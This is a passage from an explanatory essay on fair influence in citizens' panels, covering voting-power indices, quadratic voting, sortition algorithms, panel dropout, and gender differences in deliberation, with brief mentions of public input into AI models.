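Two indices are commonly used to measure this. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, considered every possible group of supporters. A voter is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without them. A voter's normalised **Banzhaf index** is the number of groups to which they are critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all voters. Among the associations, both members of each winning pair are critical, and nobody is critical when all three agree. Each association is therefore critical twice, out of a total of six, so its index is one third.

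Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, and Martin Shubik, an economist, imagined voters joining the supporters of a proposal one at a time. The pivotal voter is the one who brings the total up to the required level. The **Shapley-Shubik index** is the share of all possible orders in which a given voter is pivotal. Three associations can join in six orders. The second to join is always pivotal, and each association comes second in two of the six, so each again has one third of the power. For a voter i among n voters the formula is

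φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

where the sum covers every group of s other voters that loses without i and wins with i.

A larger example is closer to an online community where early users or investors hold most of the tokens. Ten people vote on a proposal that needs more than 50 of the 100 tokens to pass. Two of them have 40 tokens each, and the other eight have 2.5 each.

A large holder is pivotal when the people ahead of her have more than 10 tokens but no more than 50. If the other large holder is ahead of her, at most four small holders can be ahead too. If he is behind her, at least five small holders must be ahead. When k of the nine others are ahead, he is among them with probability k/9. The probabilities sum to 15/9 for the cases with him ahead (k from 1 to 5) and 10/9 for those with him behind (k from 5 to 8). All ten places in the order are equally likely, so her index is 25/9 divided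 by 10, or 27.8 per cent.

| Holders | Share of tokens | Shapley-Shubik power | Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each large holder | 40% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Both large holders | 80% | 55.6% | 47.8% |
| Each small holder | 2.5% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| All eight small holders | 20% | 44.4% | 52.2% |

These figures may understate the power of the two large holders, who have 80 per cent of the tokens but only about half the measured power. Both indices treat every voter as equally likely to side with any other. If the two large holders vote together, they decide everything and the other eight have no power. People who received their tokens for the same reason, such as having invested early, may well agree often.

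The small holders would lose power by copying this tactic. If they form a bloc while the large holders remain independent, there are three players with 40, 40 and 20 tokens, and any two can win together. Each player then has a third of the power, so uniting reduces the eight small holders' combined share of power from 44 to 33 per cent.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey advise against making power, rather than weight, proportional to stakes. Their theorem uses weights, and small groups offer few possible distributions of power. With two voters there are only three: all the power to one, all to the other, or half each. In large electorates, weight and power are usually close. An index is therefore most useful for checking a small panel's weights, and the council should repeat the calculation with likely allies counted as one voter. Neither index measures the influence people have through discussion.

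Weights need care if panel members act as delegates for neighbourhoods of different sizes. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) asked which weights would give every individual the same influence on the final decision. If people's preferences are independent of where they live, the weights should be proportional to the square root of population. The usual explanation is that one person's chance of tipping a vote inside a neighbourhood falls roughly with the square root of its size, so the delegate's weight should rise at the same rate. A neighbourhood of 10,000 would then get five times the weight of one with 400. But if opinion divides along neighbourhood lines, Kurz and colleagues find that weights proportional to population soon become the better rule, which would give the larger neighbourhood 25 times the weight. The council therefore has to judge how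 polarised the neighbourhoods are before it can call either rule fair.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care without asking anyone to measure their stakes. The economist Glen Weyl and the statistician Steven Lalley developed the theory. Voters buy votes at a total price equal to the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 token, two cost 4, three cost 9 and four cost 16. In Lalley and Weyl's version, voters pay with money, but conveners usually give each person a budget of tokens to spend across several questions or options.

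Suppose the three people in the earlier example each care four times as much about passing their own proposal as about stopping either of the others, and each has 18 tokens. They do best to spend 16 tokens on four votes for their own proposal and 1 token on a single vote against each of the others. Every proposal then passes by four votes to two, the same result as weighting votes by stake. Anyone who exaggerates their stake in one question now has to take tokens from another.

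Because the tokens needed are the square of the number of votes, each extra vote takes more tokens than the last. A voter keeps adding votes on a question until the next one isn't worth the tokens, so the number they cast is proportional to how much they care. If each token gave one vote, the best plan would be to put everything on the question one cares about most. Suppose each of the three people cares three-quarters as much about stopping each of the others' proposals as about passing their own. With one vote per token, each backs only their own proposal and all three pass, although each does more harm than good. With quadratic voting and 34 tokens each, every proposal gets four votes for and six against, and fails.

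This reasoning assumes that the panel votes on several questions and that an extra vote is equally likely to change the result on each. If the panel votes only once, on two options, leftover tokens are worthless, so everyone spends all their tokens and the result doesn't show how much anyone cares.

Equal budgets also cannot reflect that one person has more at stake overall than another. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca defend a similar ideal, in which everyone has the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby object that this shares out votes equally for the sake of it, when the point of having a vote is to influence the decisions that shape one's life. Equal budgets are probably still easier for a convener to defend, because they don't require anyone to prove a stake.

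Some people recommend quadratic voting for a different purpose, to limit the advantage of those who start with more tokens. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose a version for governing AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. People would contribute tokens for or against letting an agent run, and each person's votes would equal the square root of the tokens they gave. The agent would receive computing power only if net support was high enough. In their example, five supporters give 4 tokens each and one objector gives 36. The objector gives more tokens than the supporters combined, but the supporters have ten votes to the objector's six, so the agent runs.

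This only discounts wealth, although Chandra and colleagues write that it filters wealth out. Their model lets people start with different amounts, and an objector with 121 tokens would have eleven votes and could outvote all five supporters.

The example of the ten token holders shows how much inequality can remain. If everyone spends everything on one option, each large holder gets about 6.3 votes (the square root of 40) and each small holder about 1.6. This reduces the ratio between them from 16:1 to 4:1, and the large holders' share of the votes from 80 to exactly 50 per cent. The large holders can no longer win alone, but they need only one of the eight others to join them. Their combined Shapley-Shubik power falls only from 55.6 to 53.3 per cent if they act separately, and from 100 to 89 per cent if they act as a bloc. Even this modest protection depends on nobody being able to split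 tokens among several accounts.

### The Inclusive.AI experiment

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, tested quadratic voting and unequal tokens in a user deliberation. They recruited 114 adults in the United States who already used generative AI, and paid them $30 each. The participants used Inclusive.AI, an online platform that records votes on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. They read an interpretation by GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models, of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Each participant discussed it first with a chatbot and then with a group of other participants. They then had 48 hours to vote on four options for changing the model:

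- keep the current model;
- provide more specific facts;
- add a way for users to give feedback;
- analyse the speakers' emotions and sentiment.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions. They report 26 to 30 people in each. Two conditions used quadratic voting and two used weighted voting, in which each token is worth one vote and people can divide their tokens among the options. For each voting method, one group had equal tokens, and in the other a fifth of the people held 80 per cent of the tokens, the same split as among the ten token holders. Participants did not know which condition they were in. The published tables label weighted voting "ranked", although participants did not rank the options.

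The next table shows the average share of their tokens that people put on each option, and their average satisfaction with the voting process on a five-point scale. The shares add up to less than 100 per cent, presumably because some people left tokens unspent.

| Condition | People | Keep model | More facts | Feedback | Emotions | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% | 3.89 |
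| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% | 3.93 |

More specific facts came first in all four conditions, but by only two percentage points under quadratic voting with unequal tokens. With so few people in each group, that lead could easily be due to chance.

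These averages count every participant equally, however many tokens they held, so they show what people wanted but not which option won. For example, 30 voters under the 20/80 split would include 24 small holders and six large holders. If the small holders put all their tokens on facts and the large holders put all theirs on emotions, a table like this would show 80 per cent for facts, but emotions would win the weighted vote with 80 per cent of the tokens.

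Sharma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large holders influenced the outcome, because the gap between feedback and emotions was narrower in the 20/80 conditions. It fell from about 11 to 9 points under quadratic voting and from 10 to 5 under weighted voting. But these averages ignore token holdings, so they can't show the effect of those holdings, and differences of this size would be unsurprising between different groups of under 30 people.

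The satisfaction scores are close together, and the highest came from a condition with unequal tokens. This doesn't mean that people like inequality, because a satisfied participant may not have realised that somebody else held sixteen times as many tokens. Sharma and colleagues list the nine statements used to produce the scores, which cover topics such as whether the voting method was fair and whether participants felt able to shape the model.

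The distribution of tokens had a clearer effect on answers to another set of questions, adapted from the Varieties of Democracy project, which rates how democratic countries are. Equal tokens raised perceived political equality by 0.81 points (p < 0.001). In the abstract, Sharma and colleagues credit quadratic voting with strengthening this perception, but the coefficient they report is for equal tokens. They also report that both quadratic voting (0.48) and equal tokens (0.40) had benefits for trust in the process and fear of unexpected outcomes. In further analysis, they found a large interaction of 1.15, which suggests that most of the benefit came from combining the two.

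Sharma and colleagues also claim that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. The experiment had no condition with an ordinary one-vote ballot, and the published results do not separate marginalised participants from the rest. To support the claim, the researchers would need to publish which option won in each condition, by tokens or votes cast, and recount the same ballots with one vote per person.

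## Selecting the participants

Voting weights divide influence only among the people on the panel, so how the council picks them can matter more than the weights. The simplest method would be a lottery in which every resident of the town has the same chance of being picked. A large enough panel would then represent every group roughly in proportion to its share of the town, including groups nobody had thought of counting. But most people invited to spend several weekends discussing a plot of land would probably refuse.

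Conveners therefore run sortition in two stages. They invite a random sample of residents, often thousands, and then hold the lottery among those who volunteer. Each volunteer reports a few characteristics, such as age and education, and a computer program called the selection algorithm draws a panel that meets the quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of members from each group. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, give the example of a 100-member panel for Wisconsin. Since 42 per cent of the state's people are Democrats, the quota might require between 40 and 44 Democrats.

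### Sending the invitations

Even the first stage is rarely a plain lottery. The Nordic countries have central population registers, from which organisers can easily draw names. Britain and the United States have none, so organisers write to random households on postal lists. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) cites survey research that found these lists under-represent rural areas, Hispanic households and households that don't speak English, among others.

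In Germany each municipality keeps its own register, and organisers must ask each one for access. The organisers of a national assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to at most 80 municipalities and still give every resident the same chance of an invitation. Many municipalities are also reluctant to let organisers write to more than about a tenth of their residents. For equal chances, a village of 1,000 people should receive about a quarter of a letter on average, which organisers can achieve by sending it 100 letters in about one draw in 400. Past organisers had to relax the limits on letters and municipalities, but Gölz and colleagues show how to meet all the conditions at once.

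### Why volunteers have unequal chances

Suppose half the town's adults have a degree, but 80 of the 100 volunteers do. A plain lottery for 20 seats would give each volunteer a 20 per cent chance and produce a panel with about 16 graduates. To match the town, the council reserves ten seats for graduates and ten for non-graduates. Each of the 80 graduates then has a 12.5 per cent chance, and each of the 20 non-graduates has a 50 per cent chance. No algorithm can make these chances equal while keeping to the quotas.

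The gap, which seems unfair to graduates, disappears if one counts everyone the council invited. Suppose the council wrote to 1,000 graduates and 1,000 non-graduates, and ten of each ended up on the panel. An invited person in either group then had a 1 per cent chance of selection before deciding whether to reply. The quota only offsets the graduates' higher rate of volunteering, which was four times that of non-graduates. That chance was fair to people who stayed away because they had no interest in the plot, but not to those who couldn't find childcare.

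Unequal chances also give people a reason to lie. A graduate who claims to have no degree becomes one of 21 people competing for ten seats, and her chance rises from 12.5 to about 48 per cent. Each honest non-graduate's chance falls only from 50 to about 48 per cent. But if ten graduates lie, 30 people compete for those ten seats, and graduates take a third of them on average. The panel would appear balanced but contain about 13 graduates. The council could ask for proof, but people have no document showing that they lack a degree.

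*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) reports organisers' accounts of such lies. Those who lie tend to claim membership of marginalised groups, which are usually scarce in the pool, and they lie mostly about characteristics that are hard to check. They also seem to act alone. This evidence is anecdotal and covers only the lies organisers noticed. In open online processes, one person may also enter under several false identities.

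### What overlapping quotas leave open

With a single quota category, the seats and the pool settle everyone's chances, as long as the lottery treats people in the same group alike. Several overlapping categories leave more room. Suppose the council sends more letters and gets 200 volunteers for the 20 seats, an average chance of 10 per cent. The panel must have ten graduates and ten non-graduates, and also ten renters and ten homeowners. The pool contains:

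- 75 graduates who rent;
- 75 non-graduates who own their homes;
- 49 graduates who own their homes;
- Dina, the only non-graduate who rents.

A graduate homeowner on the panel counts as both a graduate and a homeowner. To keep both counts at ten, the panel must then also include a non-graduate who rents, and Dina is the only one. Every valid panel therefore includes either Dina and exactly one of the 49 graduate homeowners, or none of these 50 people. If Dina is selected with probability p, each graduate homeowner is selected with probability p/49, so the council can raise each of their chances only by raising Dina's by 49 times as much.

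Three selection algorithms settle this trade-off differently. Leximin, which the computer scientist Bailey Flanigan and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2021, makes the lowest chance in the pool as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It puts Dina on every panel. Minimax makes the highest chance as low as possible. Goldilocks, which Baharav and Flanigan proposed, penalises both extremes by minimising

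max / average + γ × average / min

where max, average and min are the highest, average and lowest chances in the pool. The number γ (gamma) sets how much weight low chances get compared with high ones, and Baharav and Flanigan mostly set it to 1. For this pool the formula becomes p/0.1 + 0.1 × 49/p, which is smallest when p is 0.7.

| Algorithm | Dina | Each of the 150 others | Each graduate homeowner | A graduate homeowner who lies |
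|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 12.0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Minimax | 13.2% | 13.2% | 0.3% | 13.0% |
| Goldilocks | 70% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 49% |

In the last column, one of the 49 falsely claims to rent and to have no degree, so the pool appears to contain two people like Dina. Under Leximin, the liar is certain of a seat. Minimax limits the gain from lying best, but it leaves honest graduate homeowners with almost no chance of selection, and in other pools it gives some volunteers no chance. Goldilocks gives honest graduate homeowners more than two-thirds of the chance they have under Leximin and halves the liar's chance, though lying still greatly improves the odds of selection.

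Baharav and Flanigan also worked out the worst that c colluding people can do in a pool of n. Under Goldilocks with γ at 1, they can raise a colluder's chance of selection by at most a fixed multiple of √c/n, and the lowest chance in the pool stays at least a fixed multiple of 1/(n√c). Under Leximin, the gain can reach a fixed multiple of c/n. If a quarter of the volunteers collude, c/n is 25 per cent however large the pool, but √c/n falls from 2.5 per cent with 400 volunteers to 1.25 per cent with 1,600. A council using Goldilocks can therefore weaken colluders by sending more letters to enlarge the pool. Apart from fixed multiples, no algorithm can guarantee the same lowest chance with a smaller gain.

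These bounds assume that every combination of characteristics in the pool has many members, at least as many as the colluders and the panel seats combined. Dina's pool doesn't meet this condition, and most real pools probably don't either. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out that pools with many quotas contain few people who match on every characteristic. The results on real data are therefore a better guide to what a council can expect.

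In seven of nine real pools, Goldilocks kept both the lowest and the highest chance of selection within 10 per cent of the best possible. But only five of the pools could test how well an algorithm limits the highest chance, because in the other four the quotas guaranteed somebody a seat under every algorithm. Goldilocks came within 10 per cent on both measures in three of those five. In the hardest pool, its lowest chance was 70 per cent of the best possible and its highest was 38 per cent above the best possible, while Leximin's highest was 3.5 times the best possible. Minimax's lowest chance was zero or close to it in eight of the nine pools.

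Baharav and Flanigan then simulated one person who claims whichever characteristics are scarcest. When they duplicated every volunteer to imitate a larger pool, the liar's gain shrank under Goldilocks but stayed the same under Maximin, a simpler relative of Leximin that maximizes only the lowest chance of selection. Goldilocks is therefore the safer choice if the quotas depend on characteristics the council can't check. Otherwise, Leximin's weakness matters much less.

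### The choice between equally fair lotteries

Two lotteries can give everyone the same chance of selection and still produce different panels. Suppose two seats are to be filled from four people: Ana, Ben, Cleo and Emil. A coin toss could choose either Ana and Ben or Cleo and Emil, or a draw could pick any of the six possible pairs with equal probability. Everyone has a 50 per cent chance under both lotteries, but under the coin toss Ana never sits with Cleo.

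The usual programs for Leximin and Goldilocks are closer to the coin toss, since they build their lotteries from relatively few panels. De Azevedo and Gölz propose choosing uniformly among all valid panels, a method they call MaxEntropy. This gives the same result as drawing 20 names from a hat and starting again until a draw meets every quota. The program uses a much faster method, and it found a panel for 78 of 86 real pools.

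To test the method on characteristics without quotas, de Azevedo and Gölz hid one category at a time, such as age, selected panels using the rest, and checked how often the panels met the hidden quota. For many hidden categories, the usual programs had no chance of meeting it, because none of the few panels in their lotteries did. MaxEntropy did better, but it makes people's chances of selection less equal. The lowest chance averaged 3.4 per cent across 47 pools, against 8.0 for Leximin and 7.7 for Goldilocks.

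A second version of the method avoids much of this problem. It takes the selection chances that Leximin or Goldilocks would give and spreads the lottery over as many panels as those chances allow. With Leximin's chances, panels contained about 10 per cent more distinct combinations of characteristics than the usual program produced. But this version is slow and finished for only 48 of the 86 pools with Leximin's chances and 43 with Goldilocks's.

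### A lottery that outsiders can check

A volunteer who doesn't get a seat can't tell a fair lottery from a fixed one. Organisers can address this by converting the algorithm's lottery into a list of equally likely panels, typically 1,000, some of which may be repeated. They publish the list before the draw, with code numbers in place of names. Then they select the panel by drawing three digits in public, for example with numbered balls.

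A volunteer who appears on 125 of the 1,000 panels can work out that her chance of selection is 12.5 per cent. Anyone can compare volunteers' chances and watch the draw. If the organisers also publish each code number's characteristics, outsiders can check that every panel meets the quotas. But they can't tell from the list whether the council sent its invitations at random, left a volunteer out of the pool or accepted false answers.

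Rounding each person's chance of selection to a whole number of panels could hurt people whose chances are already low. Baharav and Flanigan prove a guarantee that requires at least n√n panels for a pool of n people, or about 2,800 for a pool of 200. But on their real data, 1,000 panels left the highest and lowest chances almost unchanged. A fourth digit would raise the number of panels to 10,000 with little extra effort.

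MaxEntropy is harder to fit into this procedure because it spreads the lottery over far too many panels to print. De Azevedo and Gölz would publish a random sample of them. With 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 published panels, they can guarantee with 99 per cent confidence that no volunteer's share of the published panels differs from their true chance of selection by more than 2.5 percentage points. This guarantee is weak for someone whose chance is 2 per cent, but the typical error is much smaller. Such a person should appear on about 200 panels, give or take 14.

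### When members drop out

Months can pass between the lottery and the first meeting, and some members never arrive. Assos and colleagues compared dropout at 25 assemblies, three in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at higher rates. Likely causes include illness, a late change at work or childcare falling through, and people with less money find these problems harder to solve. Dropout can therefore undo the balance the quotas created.

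Organisers choose alternates, or substitutes, in advance because it is too late to recruit them by the first day. Some select a whole second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others recruit extra members from groups in which they expect dropouts.

The mix of alternates matters as well as the number. Suppose each of the ten non-graduates on the river panel has a 20 per cent chance of dropping out and each of the ten graduates a 5 per cent chance, and the council can afford four alternates. With two from each group, the council has a 67 per cent chance of being able to replace every dropout with someone from the same group. With three non-graduates and one graduate, the chance rises to 80 per cent. With four non-graduates, it falls to 58 per cent because the council has no one to replace a missing graduate.

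Real panels have several quotas at once, so Assos and colleagues use an algorithm to choose the alternates. It uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then simulates 300 possible sets of losses. It then finds the alternates who would keep the panel closest to its quotas on average. When the researchers assumed that the estimates were exactly right, a set of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as replacements picked from the whole remaining pool once it was known who had dropped out. Organisers who now select a complete second panel could then halve the number of alternates they pay.

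The results were less clear when Assos and colleagues used the people who had actually dropped out of the three American assemblies. No method did best in all three. A version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did best in two, although only one person had left one of those assemblies. The dropout estimates were accurate for just one assembly, which isn't surprising because each assembly's estimates were based on only the other two. The cruder methods that resemble current practice mostly did worse in all three. The careful search therefore already seems worth using, but better records are needed to estimate who will drop out.

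*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, by Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), presents a method for selecting a panel without alternates that should still be about the right size and balance after some members drop out. The method plans for the worst set of dropouts that could occur if the forecasts were wrong by up to a chosen amount. Organisers can also set a minimum and maximum chance of selection.

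Gambhir and colleagues tested this on data from six Australian assemblies, using simulated dropouts and dropout forecasts that could be wrong by up to 15 percentage points. They compared it with the method of Assos and colleagues, adapted to choose a whole panel. The new method produced a final panel size closer to the target in five of the six assemblies. For a target of 50, for example, an average of 49.2 members remained, compared with 54.6 under the adapted method. These tests did not limit how unequal people's chances of selection could be. The new method balanced groups better only when the forecasts were badly wrong.

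They also measured how far equal chances conflict with protection against dropout. As they relaxed the limits from requiring nearly equal chances to setting no limits, the worst departure from a quota shrank by 30 to 80 per cent of that quota's maximum, or three to eight seats if the maximum is ten. Assos and colleagues don't try to equalise chances, since their method picks the best alternates without a lottery. They acknowledge that this may favour groups whose members rarely drop out and give people another reason to lie about themselves.

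For a panel of 20, a short list of alternates is probably the better choice, because the council can see who is missing before choosing replacements. It could compile several lists of nearly equal quality and draw one by lot, which would restore some of the randomness that a fixed list removes.

### What quotas cannot repair

Every method described so far selects from the volunteers, so none can add the views of people who did not reply to the invitation letter. Suppose 30 per cent of the town's non-graduates distrust the council, but only 10 per cent of the non-graduates who volunteer do. On average, one of the ten members in the seats reserved for non-graduates will distrust the council, when an accurate sample would include three. The panel can meet its education quota exactly and still have too few members who distrust the council. Quotas correct for self-selection only to the extent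 that the volunteers in each group resemble the people in that group who did not volunteer.

The hidden-category test by de Azevedo and Gölz used characteristics that the volunteers had reported. It therefore shows how well a lottery represents groups without quotas, but not how much volunteers differ from people who declined to take part. A more random lottery reproduces the pool of volunteers more faithfully, including any ways in which that pool differs from the wider population.

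The same limit applies when developers of AI systems use sortition to decide whose judgements should shape a model. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes using Leximin to draw a panel of 145 from people who had rated a model's answers, with quotas on seven attributes to match the American population. The panel met every quota, and every group with an active quota was within 4.4 percentage points of its target. But everyone on the panel had already chosen to rate answers, and people who do that may differ from other Americans in ways the seven attributes don't capture.

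A council can learn a little about refusers by printing two or three questions about the plot on the reply card and asking people to return it even if they decline. If the refusers who answer are much more hostile to building flats than the volunteers, the council could add a quota for opinion on that question. It would still know nothing about people who returned no card. Paying members and providing childcare would probably help more, because both bring people into the pool who would otherwise be missing.

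### Who chooses the categories

Adding a quota for opinion is also a use of power. Suppose one resident in 20 lives on a street that floods, but 15 of the 100 volunteers do. Without a quota for those streets, a panel of 20 will contain about three of their residents. A quota proportional to the population would reduce this to one. A councillor who wants flats can argue for the quota because it makes the panel more representative, and one who wants a park can argue against it because the flooded households have more at stake. Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice between them may decide the vote.

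De Azevedo and Gölz argue that a uniform draw among valid panels leaves organisers no discretion beyond the quotas, which they already have to justify. This removes one source of suspicion, but whoever sets the quotas still has discretion, including over how to divide each category. A panel of ten female graduates and ten male non-graduates would meet separate quotas for sex and education but include no women without degrees. The council could add a quota for each combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and each new quota rules out more panels. With too many quotas, some volunteers fit no valid panel and have no chance of being selected.

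The council should therefore fix the categories and their limits before it opens the replies, and give a reason for each. If too few people from some group volunteer, it may have to loosen a quota. It should then publish the old and new limits together so residents can see which group lost seats.

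## Keeping influence equal during the discussion

Members chosen by a fair lottery and given equal votes can still sway each other unequally before the vote. The statistician Morris DeGroot set out a simple model of this influence in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Each person starts with a number, such as the amount to spend on trees. In every round, each person replaces their number with a weighted average of everyone's numbers, including their own. The weights represent how much attention each person gives to each view.

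Suppose Ben chairs the discussion about trees. He wants to spend £100,000, while Ana and Cleo want £40,000 each. If they voted now, £40,000 would win by two to one. Instead they talk, and all three give the chair's view a weight of one half and each of the other views a quarter. In thousands of pounds, everyone's new figure is

½ × 100 + ¼ × 40 + ¼ × 40 = 70

The group now approves £70,000 unanimously in a secret ballot. Each person had one vote, but Ben's view had half the weight in the figure they agreed on. With equal weights, they would have settled on £60,000.

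People can also gain influence by listening less. Suppose Ben and Cleo give all three views equal weight, but Ana gives 80 per cent to her own and 10 per cent to each of theirs. They now need many rounds to agree. Ana's share of the final consensus, s, must stay the same after another round of averaging, so s = 0.8s + (1 − s)/3. Ana's share is therefore 62.5 per cent, and Ben and Cleo have less than 19 per cent each, even though they give her view the same weight as each other's.

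The model leaves out a lot, including whether people's reasons are good or bad. It also predicts that people who keep listening to one another will end up agreeing, which many panels don't. But it does show that vote counts can't reveal who influenced whom, so researchers have to look at the discussion itself or compare opinions before and after it.

### Speaking time and authority

The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion favours people who are already privileged. Some people are better at making the calm, general arguments that succeed in deliberation, and some are listened to whatever they say. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, quote her view that if some kinds of people routinely speak more, "participation isn't equal, and one democratic standard has fallen". They ran an experiment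 to find out when women speak less than men.

The researchers recruited 470 people at two sites in the United States and formed 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned how many women each group had, from none to five, and whether it had to decide by majority or unanimously. Each group discussed how to redistribute money its members would later earn from a task, which turned out to be correcting spelling mistakes. The options ranged from letting everyone keep their own earnings to sharing everything equally. The groups talked without a moderator for 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track.

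Equal participation would give each person 20 per cent of the talking time. The table shows the average share for each man and each woman in the mixed groups, with the gap in percentage points.

| Women in the group | Majority: man | Majority: woman | Gap | Unanimity: man | Unanimity: woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 8.8* | 20.5% | 17.9% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 5.6* | 21.6% | 17.6% | 4.0 |
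| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 9.2* | 24.0% | 17.3% | 6.7* |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | −2.1 | 28.9% | 17.8% | 11.1* |

An asterisk marks a gap that was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-tailed test.

Under majority rule, women spoke as much as men only when there were four women and one man. Under unanimity, the gap was small when there were few women and largest when there were four. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that a group that needs everyone's agreement tries harder to include whoever is outnumbered. This brings a lone woman close to an equal share of the talking and gives a lone man much more than an equal share. Each woman's share under unanimity hardly changes as the number of women rises, so the gap widens almost entirely because each man talks more.

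Neither rule is therefore best for every group. Karpowitz and colleagues advise conveners to use unanimity when men outnumber women and majority rule when women are a large majority. With three women and two men, a significant gap remained under both rules.

Members who spoke more also tended to have more authority. After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Where women were the minority, a woman came first in 25 per cent of cases under unanimity and 13 per cent under majority rule. Where women were the majority, the figures were 53 per cent under unanimity and 73 per cent under majority rule. A lone woman never came first under majority rule. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that speaking time explains 59 per cent of the joint effect of decision rule and group composition on the gap in influence. This estimate is less certain than the other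 figures because the researchers randomised the groups but not how much each person talked, and someone may talk more because the others already defer to her.

Interruptions seem to partly explain unequal influence. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant report that when women were few and the group decided by majority rule, women received more hostile than supportive interruptions while speaking, and then came to be seen as less influential, both by themselves and by others. When the group had to decide unanimously, or included many women, supportive interruptions outnumbered hostile ones. Men did not show this pattern. SSRC's *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups* lists "but", "no" and changing the subject as examples of hostile interruptions, and "good point" and "I see" as examples of supportive ones. Mendelberg and colleagues also describe a study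 of witnesses before an all-male US Senate committee. Male witnesses interrupted the senators about as often as the senators interrupted them, while female witnesses interrupted once for every three times they were interrupted.

The experiment had only six to ten groups for each combination of rule and composition, and all the participants were white and non-Hispanic. Because each group had five members, it also couldn't test equal numbers of men and women. The main result does extend beyond the laboratory, since SSRC reports nearly identical patterns of speech on American school boards. SSRC also warns that a consensus rule may slow decisions and benefit people who want to keep things as they are. On the river panel, one member who wanted the plot left empty could block every other option. The experiment did not test anything like Snohomish County's 80 per cent threshold, which falls between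 the two rules.

### Polarisation and domination

The people who talk most may not persuade anyone, so the next step is to check whose opinions change and in which direction.

Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, warned that groups tend to move towards a more extreme version of what their members already thought, which psychologists call group polarisation. People who mildly favour gun control, for example, will probably favour it quite strongly after talking to one another. Sunstein gives two main causes. People want to keep their standing in the group, so doubters stay quiet or shift their position. The group also has a limited pool of arguments. If seven of eight members lean towards building flats, most of the group's arguments will be for flats, and those seven will hear new reasons for their existing view.

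Mixing people with different views should therefore help, but Sunstein points out that mixed groups tend to give least weight to their low-status members, who may need to meet separately first to work out what they think. In the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues, women talked longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority. A council could let tenants or teenagers meet on their own before joining the mixed panel, so that they develop their arguments but still have to defend them to others.

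Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for these effects in 21 Deliberative Polls with 5,736 participants. James Fishkin, one of the co-authors, developed the method. The participants discussed 139 issues in 372 small groups. Each group counts once for every issue it discussed, which gives 2,601 group-issue pairs. Luskin and colleagues put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated three measures for each pair:

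- **Homogenisation** is the standard deviation of the group's opinions before the discussion minus the standard deviation afterwards. It is positive if opinions moved closer together.
- **Polarisation** is the change in the group's average opinion, with a positive sign if the average moved towards the end of the scale it was already nearer to.
- **Domination** is the same change, with a positive sign if the average moved in the direction of the advantaged members' starting opinion. The advantaged were men, people with above-median education or income, or people with all three advantages.

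Suppose a group's average support for flats is 0.6 and the average among its richer members is 0.8. If the group's average rises to 0.65, polarisation and domination are both 0.05. If it falls to 0.55, both are −0.05.

| Measure | Average | Share of pairs above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

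The range for domination covers the different definitions of advantage. Domination was very slightly positive when advantage was defined by gender and negative when it was defined by education. Participants changed their minds by about a fifth of the scale on average, but they did not routinely move towards an extreme or towards the views of the advantaged. On average, advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged generally moved slightly further.

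This is good evidence that discussion doesn't have to produce what Sunstein and Sanders feared. Sunstein had noted that Fishkin's groups did not systematically polarise, and credited the balanced materials they received. But Luskin and colleagues measure changes of opinion, not who spoke or who had authority, so their results don't contradict those of Karpowitz and colleagues. A group could ignore its women and still score zero for domination. Fishkin also has an interest in the method's success.

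Deliberative Polls have moderators and briefing materials, but they don't ask participants to reach a joint decision, and they discourage shows of hands. Luskin and colleagues think that pressure to decide together may allow more social influence. The river panel will have to decide together, as the groups in the gender experiment did, so the council can copy the moderators and briefing materials but can't assume that it will get the same results as Deliberative Polls.

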